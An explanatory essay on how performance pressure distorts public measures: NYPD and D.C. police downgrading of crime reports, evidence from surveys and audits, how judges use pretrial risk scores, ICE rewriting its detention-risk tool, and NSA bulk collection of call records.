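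Suppose that the precinct recorded 100 grand larcenies in one month last year and 103 in the same month this year. The commander will have to explain a 3% rise. Supervisors could lower the recorded value of the property stolen in five of the 103 cases so that they no longer count as grand larcenies. The total would then fall to 98, and the commander could report a 2% drop without anyone inventing or destroying a report.

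Some of these corrections are fair, because people do overvalue what they have lost. City Journal treats the eBay check as a minor matter for that reason. The check becomes manipulation when supervisors apply it only to thefts just above the grand larceny threshold. An auditor would struggle to tell the difference, because a report that values the stolen goods at $880 and classifies the theft as petty larceny is consistent either way.

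Retired officers also told Eterno and colleagues that supervisors recorded burglaries as criminal trespass and thefts as lost property. One officer saw a robbery recorded as two misdemeanours, a larceny and an assault. Other officers told victims that they had to come to the station to report a crime. Patrol officer Adrian Schoolcraft secretly recorded supervisors in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct telling officers not to take robbery reports from victims who would not come in. The NYPD's own investigators later confirmed a "concerted effort to deliberately underreport crime" there.

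These practices can defeat the purpose of the system. Allinson describes a detective who, while questioning a rape suspect, discovered six earlier rapes by the same man that officers had recorded as lesser crimes, mostly trespass. None of the six would have appeared on a commander's map of rapes, which was meant to reveal such patterns early.

### What retired officers reported

Most of the systematic evidence comes from John Eterno, a retired NYPD captain who teaches criminal justice, and Eli Silverman, an emeritus professor who had earlier written a generally favourable book about the department's reforms. In 2008 they surveyed retired officers ranked captain or above, and 491 replied, a response rate of about 41% based on City Journal's figure of 1,200 surveys mailed. Of the 309 who had served under CompStat, about half knew of changes to crime reports, and 78% of those thought that at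 least some of the changes were unethical. The 309 rated management's demand for accurate figures at 6.52 out of ten, compared with 7.18 among those who had retired earlier. *NYPD's Compstat* (Eterno and Silverman, 2010), which drew on questions about management pressure, concluded that such pressure helped to explain unethical reporting.

City Journal raised several good objections to the survey. The 87 respondents who knew of "highly unethical" changes could have been describing 87 incidents or 17, since a scandal in one precinct becomes known to everyone. The survey did not ask whether they had seen the changes firsthand. The summary also omitted how many of the earlier retirees knew of altered reports, so readers had no baseline. And the captains' union, which disliked CompStat, had paid for the survey.

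To get a baseline, Eterno and colleagues emailed a second survey to 4,069 retired officers of all ranks in March 2012, and 1,962 (48%) replied. They analysed 1,770 of the replies by date of retirement. The pressure scores are averages on a scale from one to ten.

| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of reports changed to improve the figures | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
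| Pressure to reduce major crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade major crimes | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to record crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |
| Pressure to obey legal and constitutional rules | 6.35 | 6.59 | 5.95 |

The manipulation seems to have increased most after 2002, under Kelly and Mayor Michael Bloomberg, rather than in 1994, which suggests that CompStat alone did not cause it. In CompStat's first years, pressure for accuracy rose along with pressure to cut crime, and the small rise in pressure to downgrade crimes was not statistically significant. Later, pressure to cut crime kept growing, while pressure for accuracy fell back and pressure to follow the law dropped below its pre-CompStat level. One respondent who retired in 2010 wrote that CompStat "started out as a good thing and went bad". Eterno and colleagues suggest that each further decrease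 was harder to produce honestly because reported crime had already fallen by more than 60% by 2001.

The dates are less certain than they look, because the questionnaire limited everyone who had retired in 1994 or later to reporting what they knew from 1994 onwards. Someone who retired in 1996 therefore had two years to learn of an altered report, while someone who retired in 2010 had sixteen. Part of the jump after 2002 must come from this longer exposure. The figure for 1994 to 2001 also looks worse once exposure is considered, because those officers had at most eight years to see what the earlier group saw over whole careers.

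The sample came from retirees who had signed up to an NYPD contact list and offered to help in emergencies, so Eterno and colleagues expect it to favour the department. "Personal knowledge" could include something a retiree had heard from a colleague. Officers who said they felt more pressure to downgrade crimes were also much more likely to say they knew of altered reports, but a resentful retiree might give damaging answers to both questions. The surveys are good evidence that many officers knew of downgrading, but they don't measure how many crimes it hid.

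### Checking the fall against other records

The criminologist Franklin Zimring compared the NYPD's figures for homicide, robbery, burglary and car theft with insurance claims, health statistics and victim surveys, and found strong correlations. He accepted that every force he knew of did some downgrading, but thought it too small to discredit New York's figures. City Journal cites similar work by two federal statisticians, who found that the national victim survey matched the NYPD's figures more closely after CompStat began than before. That survey asks people directly about crimes against them, so police supervisors cannot alter the answers.

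Eterno and Silverman replied that police had some influence over the medical examiner, whose records Zimring used for homicides. They also argued that police had discouraged car-theft claims by questioning victims at length and making them return to the scene. Neither argument seems strong enough to explain away most of a 77% fall in homicides.

The evidence on assault is stronger. The NYPD reported that assaults fell by nearly half between 1999 and 2006. In the same years, emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 to 47,779, and visits for assaults with firearms rose from 224 to 514. Assault visits rose 90% while hospital admissions for assault injuries rose only 15%, which suggests that hospitals may have become better at recording minor cases. Still, none of the hospital figures fell. Classifying a felony assault, unlike a homicide, also requires officers to judge how serious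 an injury is.

Comparisons of felonies with their lesser equivalents give mixed evidence of downgrading. Between 2000 and 2009 recorded burglaries fell by 41% while criminal trespass rose by 70.7%, which is roughly what one would expect if supervisors were relabelling break-ins or if officers were making more trespass arrests. For theft, The New York Sun's *City Police Crime Statistics Trustworthy, Researchers Say* reported a study that found a steady ratio of petty to grand larcenies. Dennis Smith, one of the researchers, took this as evidence against systematic downgrading. But if the threshold for grand larceny stays at $1,000 while prices rise, more thefts should qualify each year, so a steady ratio is weaker evidence than Smith supposed.

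City Journal also argued in 2014 that if Kelly's figures had been largely false, crime should have appeared to rise once he left, yet it kept falling. This works well against the claim that the fall was an illusion, but Eterno and Silverman did not quite argue that. They accept that the fall was very substantial and "strongly question the extent" of it. The argument works less well against steady manipulation, because if supervisors hide the same share of crimes every year, the total is too low but the trend is right.

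The two sides were partly measuring different things. Downgrading a few per cent of crimes hardly affects a fall of more than 70% over two decades, but commanders answered for year-to-year changes, which were often only a few per cent. The long fall can therefore be real even if the figures in any one meeting are unreliable.

### Audits and outsiders in New York

The department's defenders point to its audits, which became routine in 1999. By 2009 it was checking 47,510 crime reports a year, and the error rate had fallen from 4.4% to 1.5%. According to City Journal, the department confirmed 11 cases of intentional misreporting after 2002 and removed four commanders. The magazine also argues that a commissioner needs true figures because false ones would send officers to the wrong places. That is reasonable for commissioners, but precinct commanders have a different incentive because they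 must defend their figures at CompStat meetings.

Outsiders found the crime figures harder to check. In 2004 two police unions said publicly that officers were downgrading crimes. In 2005 Mark Pomerantz, who chaired Mayor Bloomberg's commission on police corruption, asked to see the department's crime reports. The police refused, Bloomberg would not overrule them, and Pomerantz resigned. The unions' warning and the department's refusal were both early signs of trouble, visible five years before Schoolcraft's recordings became public.

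In January 2011 Kelly appointed a committee of three former federal prosecutors to review the auditing system. He gave them three to six months, but the department did not publish their report until July 2013. The committee called the auditing programme "robust", but DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) reported the committee's estimate that the department had missed 619 felony assaults in 2009, on top of more than 16,000 that it had recorded, and 782 in 2010. With the committee's corrections, felony assaults rose by 2% between 2009 and 2010, rather than the published 1.1%, and grand larceny fell by 2.9% rather than 3.6%.

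The department's official annual error rate had missed much of this because it left out errors among the less serious offences, where a downgraded felony would end up. By including them, the committee found more than 2,000 additional grand larcenies for 2009, according to Morganteen (2013). It also found that the department had promised to retrain officers responsible for "egregious" errors but had no way of tracking whether it did.

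The committee rejected the idea that pressure from superiors caused the errors, because every officer it interviewed denied feeling any. Those officers came from four precincts that the department had chosen, and the committee had no power to compel evidence. Serving officers who talk to a panel appointed by their commissioner have more to lose than anonymous retirees, so the surveys, despite their faults, are probably better evidence on this point.

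Kelly accepted the recommendations, and the NYPD now has hundreds of officials in separate units checking about 300,000 complaints as they come in and again later. The checks find errors, but often after the public has heard the first figure. Lane (2026) found in *Crime is mostly down in NYC* that the department had announced a 3.4% fall in major crime for the second quarter of 2025 and later added more than 900 crimes, which reduced the fall to 0.5%. It also announced a fall in subway crime for the first half of that year, which later revisions turned into a rise of about 1.5%. John Hall, a retired NYPD deputy inspector, examined 95 monthly reports from 2018 to 2025 for the civic journal *Vital City* and found that the department had later revised every one upwards, by 2.7% on average.

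Police described the revisions as routine, since a victim may die weeks after an attack or a car reported stolen may turn out to have been towed. Neither reason explains a higher total, because a death only moves a case from felony assault to murder and a towed car lowers the total. The upward revisions must have other sources, such as late reports or misdemeanours that auditors upgrade. An honest audit should make such upgrades, and Eterno praised the current commissioner, Jessica Tisch, for her oversight. He still wants an outside auditor, as companies have, and says the department has resisted one.

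In April 2014 the House of Commons' Public Administration Committee reached a blunter conclusion about British police figures in *Caught red-handed*, subtitled "Why we can't count on Police Recorded Crime statistics". The committee was independent of the police, whereas the commissioner had picked the New York panel's members.

### Washington in 2025 and 2026

The Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, D.C., adopted parts of CompStat in 2002. It publishes daily figures for nine felony categories. In August 2025 President Trump declared a crime emergency in the city, put the police under the control of the US Attorney General and sent in the National Guard. Critics cited the police figures to argue that crime was already falling, and the accuracy of those figures then became a national political issue.

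For *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), the Republican majority staff of the House Oversight Committee interviewed eight district commanders, one of them suspended over the alleged alteration of crime figures. The report appeared on 14 December, six days after the police chief, Pamela Smith, announced her resignation. Commanders testified that Smith humiliated or removed people who brought her bad figures, and wanted to hear about any crime that would affect the public count before officers classified it. One commander had reported a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which the published count includes. A superior called back to say that, according to an executive assistant chief, it was "endangerment with a firearm", which the count excludes.

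The committee had a political interest in finding the figures false, and kept the commanders anonymous to protect them from retaliation. The House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff replied within days in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks*, objecting that the interviews were hidden from the public and maintaining that crime had fallen significantly since 2023. The US Attorney's office reviewed nearly 6,000 reports and found misclassification that made crime look "artificially lower", according to Fox News. Neither that review nor the House inquiry found grounds for criminal charges, according to the Associated Press (2025). In May, The Washington Times (2026) reported that the police department's own 554-page investigation had found that senior officers reclassified hundreds of crimes as lesser offences, and that 13 of them faced possible dismissal.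 But homicides, which are hard to conceal, have fallen every year since 2023, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*. As in New York, crime probably did fall, and police probably also manipulated the figures.

The Washington evidence also bears on whether CompStat or the police leadership was to blame. The city had used CompStat methods for more than twenty years, yet one commander testified that the focus on statistics began under Smith's administration, although there had always been pressure to keep crime down. That fits the New York surveys, where the worst answers came from officers who had retired long after 1994. Daily public crime figures give chiefs a way to put pressure on officers, but chiefs differ in how much pressure they apply.

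The D.C. Office of the Inspector General, which investigated at the mayor's request, reported in July 2026 that the city's police department had closed its independent review unit around 2013, while changing computer systems, and never replaced it. The unit's staff worked outside the patrol chain of command and could send back any report whose classification did not match its narrative. After it closed, district commanders and their supervisors did most of the checking, although the same figures were used to measure their own performance. The records system let authorised users change an approved report's classification without a second approval or notice to the officer who wrote it. The system logged the changes, but no unit routinely read the logs. The department's risk division had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting, even after outside inquiries began.

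Staff told the inspectors that supervisors had influenced classifications to fit the trends they expected or wanted, and that there was no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously. The inspectors concluded that the department's culture did not match its published mission and values. They examined the controls but did not test the accuracy of past figures, so their report does not establish how much crime was missing from those figures.

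The department agreed to all five of the inspectors' recommendations and is setting up a new review office, which it expects to be fully working by early 2027. But it refused one element, a regular comparison of emergency calls with the resulting crime reports. It argued that call operators do not know the criminal code, so differences between a call and the final classification are normal. The inspectors replied that they wanted the comparison to find crimes that officers had improperly altered or never written up. In August 2025 a police supervisor, apparently thinking three calls concerned one event, told a dispatcher to record them under one case number. The calls concerned three separate burglaries, which the department recorded correctly only because the dispatcher asked.

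## Risk scores in bail, sentencing and detention

Within a few days of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The defendant has not been convicted, so judges are supposed to allow release unless the risk is high enough to justify jail. Many courts now give judges a risk score to help with this decision, and some judges also see scores at sentencing. Police forces have used similar scores to list likely offenders. Only twelve American jurisdictions had pretrial scores at the start of the century. By 2022, eleven states used them statewide, as did 228 counties in other states, according to figures that Esthappan (2024) cites in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*.

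Police commanders worked to improve their precincts' CompStat figures, but a judge has no way to improve a defendant's risk score. Critics worry instead about weight drift, in which public safety comes to count for more and the defendant's liberty for less.

### What the score contains

To build a score, developers use the records of past defendants whom courts released to see who missed a court date or was arrested again. They identify facts about the defendants that correlate with those outcomes and assign points to them. One of the best-studied tools, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, mainly convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development and has helped to fund trials of it.

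Suppose a tool gives one point for an earlier conviction, one for a pending charge and two for a recent missed court date. A defendant with all three has four points. If 35% of past defendants with four points missed court after release, the forecast for this one is 35%, which might become a score of 4 on a six-point scale. A separate table, called a Decision Making Framework by PSA users, then turns that score into advice. One county may advise cash bail for scores of 4 and above, and another only for 5 and above. The 35% is an estimate that may be right or wrong, whereas the cutoff depends on how many people a county is willing to jail to prevent a missed hearing. Local officials choose it before the judge sees any defendant.

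The PSA scores a defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of committing a new crime, and adds a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how clerks in Dane County, Wisconsin, looked up each defendant's record and gave the judge a printout with these scores, the facts behind them and the framework's advice. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, heard from the lawyers and could ignore the advice. In Utah, judges make the first decision from the file alone, with nobody there to speak for the defendant.

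The printout has no estimate of how much jail would harm the defendant or whether bail would make any difference. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that a risk score forecasts only what happens if the court does not intervene. Some defendants will stay out of trouble and others will get into it, whatever the judge does. Cash bail prevents a crime in some cases and makes one more likely in others. Two defendants with the same score can respond differently to bail, so even a perfect risk score would leave out information the judge needs.

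### From conduct to danger

In "The New Penology" (1992), the legal scholars Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon argued that the purpose of American criminal justice was changing. Courts and prisons had traditionally asked what each person had done and what that person deserved or needed. Officials were now increasingly sorting people into groups by dangerousness and trying to manage the groups efficiently. One of their examples was parole, where officials used to regard a return to prison as a failure of rehabilitation but could now regard it as evidence that supervision was working.

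Bernard Harcourt, also a legal scholar, went further in *Against Prediction* (2007). He argued that methods of prediction reshape people's sense of what punishment is just. Statisticians can estimate who will reoffend, but they have no comparable way to measure what someone deserves. As the estimates become routine, Harcourt thought, it starts to seem fair that a likely reoffender should serve longer than someone else who committed the same crime. (Writers on AI judges describe a related move towards standardised judgement as "codified justice".)

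Risk scores are unlikely to have been the original cause, because very few courts had pretrial scores when Feeley and Simon were writing. Congress had already allowed federal judges to detain defendants as dangerous in the Bail Reform Act of 1984, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1987. In federal courts, then, the law authorised the addition of danger as an aim of bail. Some states also direct judges to weigh the risk of new crime, but Imai and colleagues, in their Wisconsin paper, read New York's bail statute as limiting judges to the risk that the defendant will not return. On that reading, a score for new crime would add a new aim to New York bail hearings, which would be scope drift. In most other places, it could only change how much weight judges give to an existing aim.

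Defenders of risk scores say the scores don't change the judge's task. Judges have always had to predict what defendants will do, and without a score they rely on limited information and intuition. Defenders argue that a score gives judges a better forecast and leaves the decision with them. They think scores should be compared with unaided judges, who they say are inconsistent and often biased. The best-known support for this argument is a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues using New York City data, in which an algorithm could have jailed many fewer people with no increase in crime. More than 100 civil rights and social justice organisations have argued instead that an emphasis on risk will make judges harsher.

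### Green and Chen's experiment

Defenders of risk scores assume that a score improves decision-makers' forecasts without changing how they weigh risk against other aims. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this on 2,140 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About half read short profiles of criminal defendants, and the rest read profiles of applicants for home improvement loans. The loan group had to balance the risk of default against the government's aim of helping people on low incomes. In each group, only some participants saw a risk score, which ranged from 0% to 100% and came with no advice about what to do.

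Green and Chen wanted to tell whether risk scores changed how risky participants thought defendants were or how much weight participants gave to risk. Asking the people making decisions for their estimates would have made them think about risk, so a quarter of the participants estimated risk, for 40 profiles each, and the rest made decisions, for 30 profiles each. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant as a stand-in for the risk that the deciders perceived, with separate averages for participants who saw scores and those who did not. If the defenders were right, people with and without a score would treat defendants of equal perceived risk the same way.

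In the pretrial half, the score improved the forecasts a little. It also reduced the share of defendants whom participants jailed, from 44.5% to 42.1%. But it changed how perceived risk translated into decisions. The fitted equations are

without a score: ln(odds of detention) = −2.74 + 0.60*r*

with a score: ln(odds of detention) = −3.88 + 0.87*r*

where *r* is perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so that 30% is 3, and the odds are the chance of detention divided by the chance of release. At a perceived risk of 30%, the first equation gives a 28% chance of detention and the second gives 22%. At 60%, the chances are 70% and 79%. The lines cross at about 42%. Below that, participants who saw a score were more lenient towards a defendant of the same perceived risk, and above it they were harsher.

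Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants. In group A, 60 people have a perceived risk of 30% and 40 have a perceived risk of 60%. In group B the numbers are reversed. Without a score, participants would jail about 45 people from group A and 53 from group B. With a score, they would jail 45 and 56. Each defendant's perceived risk is the same in both cases, but the gap between the groups grows from 8 people to 11 because participants' decisions depend more on risk when they see a score, and group B has more people at the higher risk level.

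The experiment showed a similar pattern for Black and white defendants. Participants rated Black defendants as riskier on average, and Green and Chen attribute the underlying difference in arrest risk to past and present discrimination. They ran a simulation to separate the effect of the change in decision-making from the effect of better forecasts. The change in decision-making alone widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, even though it reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. The result therefore shows participants sorting defendants more sharply by risk, rather than becoming harsher overall.

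The result for loans is closer to the simple case of weight drift, in which one aim counts for more at every level of risk. The score reduced participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but they rejected about as many applicants as before (23.1%, compared with 22.1%). For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. In the simulation, better forecasts alone would have cut rejections to 14.9%, but the change in decision-making pushed them back up to 23.2%. Green and Chen report this 8.3-point difference as a loss of government aid.

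Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. If judges are similar, asking them whether a tool has changed their priorities will not reveal much.

Both results have other possible explanations. In the pretrial setting, people without a score may have disagreed more about how risky each defendant was, so their decisions would have followed the average estimate only loosely. A score that brought the estimates together would then have produced a steeper line even if nobody cared more about risk. Green and Chen say their data rule out a related explanation, that the score made people more confident. The loans result is harder to explain by disagreement because rejections rose at almost every level of risk. But participants may have had a rough idea of how many applicants to refuse and kept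 to it when the estimates fell.

The larger limitation is that the participants were not judges. They earned at most about $4 for about 19 minutes of work, and their decisions sent no one to jail. A judge has habits from thousands of cases, may dislike the tool, and may get bad press if a released defendant commits a crime. The habits would probably weaken the effect, and the risk of bad press might strengthen it. Green and Chen reply that judges share many of the biases of lay people. They cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. However, that experiment did not separate the assessment's effect on the judges' forecasts of risk from its effect on how much weight they gave to risk.

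### What judges did with real scores

Kentucky has required judges to consider a pretrial score since 2011. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the state found that bail decisions changed markedly at first, though releases rose only a little. Esthappan writes that judges' use of the scores then fell as sharply as it had risen, as official support for the tool waned. Travis County, Texas, introduced its scores overnight, which let researchers compare cases just before and just after. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that pretrial detention fell by 8.5% and releases without a money bond rose by 6.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

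In Virginia, judges see risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. An early version of the main study, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. This resembles the sharper sorting in Green and Chen's pretrial experiment, but nobody measured how risky the Virginia judges thought each defendant was, so the pattern could just as well reflect better information. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggested that they had aims other than reducing risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) had already concluded, in a briefing on Kentucky and Virginia, that the effects of such tools depend on how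 judges use them.

The best evidence comes from randomised trials of the PSA. In Dane County, the judge received the printout only if the case number was even, a rule that prosecutors could not manipulate. The interim results cover 1,891 defendants. Imai and colleagues found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. They found no substantial effect on racial differences. The Utah trial covered 9,855 cases in four counties. The figures below come from the published counts for both trials.

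| | Dane County, Wisconsin | Four Utah counties |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the tool advised against simple release | 35% to 37% | 34% to 36% |
| Cases where judges without the score refused simple release | 25.2% | 81.7% |
| Cases where judges with the score refused simple release | 25.6% | 76.4% |

The tool gave much the same advice in both places, but Utah judges were more than three times as likely to refuse simple release, which is release on a promise to return, with no cash bail. The defendants and local frameworks differed, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that a court's habits matter far more than its score. In Utah, seeing the score made judges more lenient by about five percentage points, a difference too large to be chance. Where a court is already much harsher than its tool, the tool probably pulls it towards release.

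In Dane County the tool was stricter than the judge, and Imai and colleagues thought its advice might be too severe unless a community gives great weight to preventing new crime. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the tool's advice raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5% but did not make decisions more accurate. Most of that agreement would have happened without the tool. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched their risk tool's recommendations, but judges who had never seen the recommendations might match them nearly as often.

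None of these field studies measured how judges perceived risk, so they can't rule out that scores led individual judges to give more weight to danger. But if scores had strongly increased that weight, detention should have risen somewhere, and it either fell or stayed about the same.

### Using the score as a reason

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and observed one of the courts for 50 hours. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes. The judges cited scores selectively, mostly to justify punitive decisions. They had large caseloads and a legal duty both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions, and the public would blame them for mistakes. A high score helped with all of these pressures by giving them a quick and respectable reason to be strict. On this account, the scores did less to change the judges'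 aims than to help them defend some of those aims.

When a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Esthappan cites research showing that judges were more likely to be harsher than the score-based recommendation after an unrelated defendant who had been released locally was arrested for a violent crime. The pressure to detain existed before risk scores, but a high score on file adds to it, while a low one gives the judge some protection from blame.

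A child welfare study provides a rare record of officials discussing risk scores among themselves. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers decide which reports of abuse to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings that covered 207 reports. Some teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 estimating the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, but were told to do so only after an initial discussion.

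The teams welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. When a score conflicted with their judgment, they explained it away, usually by saying that the tool relied too much on a family's history or did not account for its present circumstances. Scores had no statistically significant association with decisions. Only two decisions changed, and both times a high score (16 and 20) led the team to act on a report it had meant to drop. In another discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to drop a case "because of the score". The two changes were in the direction that fear of blame would predict, but they were very few, and the teams knew that researchers were recording them.

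The design may also explain why so little changed, because the Colorado teams had made up their minds before they saw the score. This protected their judgement but also meant the county gained little from the score.

### A detention tool rewritten to match policy

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) holds people in custody while the government tries to deport them. This detention is civil, and the Supreme Court has accepted it as a way to stop people fleeing or endangering the public. In 2012 ICE's parent department adopted the Risk Classification Assessment, software that scores flight risk and risk to public safety and recommends whether to detain. The tool was meant to reduce detention by limiting it to people who posed one of those risks, according to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022). The United Nations refugee agency reviewed an early version and warned that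 its method "appears heavily weighted in favour of detention".

ICE kept the scoring rules secret. When a group of lawyers and academics asked for them, the department replied that it had no such records. The group sued, and the department settled the day before President Trump took office in January 2017. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) uses the documents to trace how ICE rewrote the tool.

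ICE had told supervisors from the start that they could override the tool to follow local policy, and they did. In January 2014 headquarters changed the scoring. It said in a memorandum that the changes would bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to the decisions staff were already making, so that supervisors would need to override it less often. ICE raised drug possession from a low-severity to a medium-severity offence and lowered the thresholds for medium risk, so the tool no longer recommended release for someone with a single possession charge in the past five years. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had based the changes on evidence of people reoffending after release. This was goal displacement, because ICE treated agreement between staff and tool as a sign of quality, and the easiest way to increase it was to change the scoring to match what staff already did.

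After ICE rewrote the flight-risk score in February 2015, the score kept its name but mostly measured how much the government wanted to deport someone. It no longer counted signs that a person was likely to cooperate, such as having a lawyer, a work permit or a pending application. Instead, it gave heavy weight to whether the person had entered the country after 1 January 2014, the cutoff the Obama administration used to define recent arrivals as an enforcement priority. A staff guide listed the recommendation that each of the administration's priorities would normally produce.

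The best-documented change came on 5 June 2017, under the Trump administration. Until then the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, so that the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compares decisions just before and just after that date and finds that the share of people released, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. Because the comparison covers a short period, slower changes in who was being arrested are unlikely to explain the drop. The study cannot separate the effect of removing the release option from that of changes made to the flight-risk scores at the same time.

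Before the change, ICE officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterwards they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to reverse them when they did. By Hausman's account, the Virginia judges whom Stevenson and Doleac studied rejected 57% of recommendations to divert someone from prison and 27% of recommendations against it. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may reject the harsher recommendation less often than these judges because they lack independence and answer to the agency that sets the tool's rules.

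Politics drove the change in 2017. The administration wanted more detention and could have ordered it without any software, but officers, reporters and courts could have argued about a written order. The software change reached every field office at once, and the new recommendations looked to officers like findings about the person in front of them. Reuters reported the change a year later. An administration is entitled to change detention policy openly and within the law, but ICE did it without saying so, which makes it drift. Evans and Koulish argue that the change also made much of the detention unconstitutional, because the recommendations no longer depended on flight risk or danger. The 2014 and 2015 changes happened under the administration that had introduced the tool to reduce detention, so the problem was not confined to one party.

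Outside checks on the tool were weak throughout. The immigration judges who reviewed ICE's decisions did not see the tool's results. Evans and Koulish asked for evidence that ICE had validated the tool's factors and weights, but received none.

### Warnings, validation and use in 2026

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had mentioned his high risk score on COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula and that using the score meant judging him by the record of a group. The court ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also carry a written warning about the secrecy of the formula, its reliance on group data and doubts about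 its fairness to minorities.

These limits are hard to enforce. A judge influenced by a score can still sincerely list other reasons, and participants in Green and Chen's experiment did not realize that they had changed how they weighed the factors. The warnings cover how far to trust the forecast but not how much weight to give it. In earlier experiments by Green and Chen, explanations and feedback did not improve how people used a score. Asking people for their own estimate before they saw the score helped modestly, and Douglas County did something similar.

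Validation rules require agencies to check a tool's forecasts against what later happened. A 2019 California law, for example, requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the results. Such a check would probably have exposed the flaw in ICE's tool, which had dropped much of the evidence about flight. It would not reveal that a county had quietly lowered the score at which its framework advises cash bail, because the forecasts would be as accurate as before. It would also miss a change in how much weight a judge gives the forecasts.

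Even basic checks can rely on very small samples. San Francisco's pretrial service ran 8,134 Public Safety Assessments in 2025. When the sheriff's office reviewed a sample, the Superior Court of California (2026) objected that it covered only 0.27% of the total, or about 22 assessments, which left a margin of error of 20 to 21 percentage points.

Risk scores remain common in 2026, and dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the PSA, but judges do not always follow the scores. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025), a bulletin from the reform group Pretrial Justice Institute, reports research that found New York City's judges do not follow their tool's recommendations and are not consistent across races when they depart from them.

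In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues propose that the tool instead forecast the likely results of each decision open to the judge. Someone would have to state in advance how bad each result is, including the jailing of a person who would have stayed out of trouble. These weights would be written down, so a legislature or a defence lawyer could dispute them. So far Imai and colleagues have described a method but have not built such a score for any court.

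## Signals intelligence since 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected far more of the communications that pass through the United States, and the FBI came to search some of them for information about Americans. Two programmes widened the mission most. One collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk until Congress ended it in 2015. The other collects foreigners' messages from American companies under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a law Congress first passed in 1978 after the Church Committee's inquiry. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the collection continued, and in early December Congress was still considering whether to restore the section.

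Both programmes grew out of a secret group of programmes, codenamed Stellar Wind, that President George W. Bush authorised without going to Congress. One programme in the group intercepted messages between suspected foreign terrorists and people in the United States without court orders. Goitein (2026), who runs the national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that wants tighter limits on surveillance, told the Senate that this clearly violated the 1978 Act. Politics explains the timing better than technology does, because the NSA had long been able to intercept international calls, but in 2001 the White House wanted it to do so without warrants. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, later found that the agencies had held ample intelligence about the plot but failed to share it and act on it.

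### Telephone records under Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that the 1978 Act created, to order a business to hand over records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the government persuaded the court that the complete call records of large telephone companies were relevant, arguing that nobody could know in advance which calls would matter. The companies then sent the NSA new records every day, showing the numbers, time and length of each call but not what anyone said.

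Analysts could search the records only from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, but they could then follow its contacts through three steps. If every number had 75 contacts and none overlapped, the first step would reach 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third 421,875. Real contacts overlap, so the figure would be lower, but one search could still bring in the records of a great many people with no connection to the suspect.

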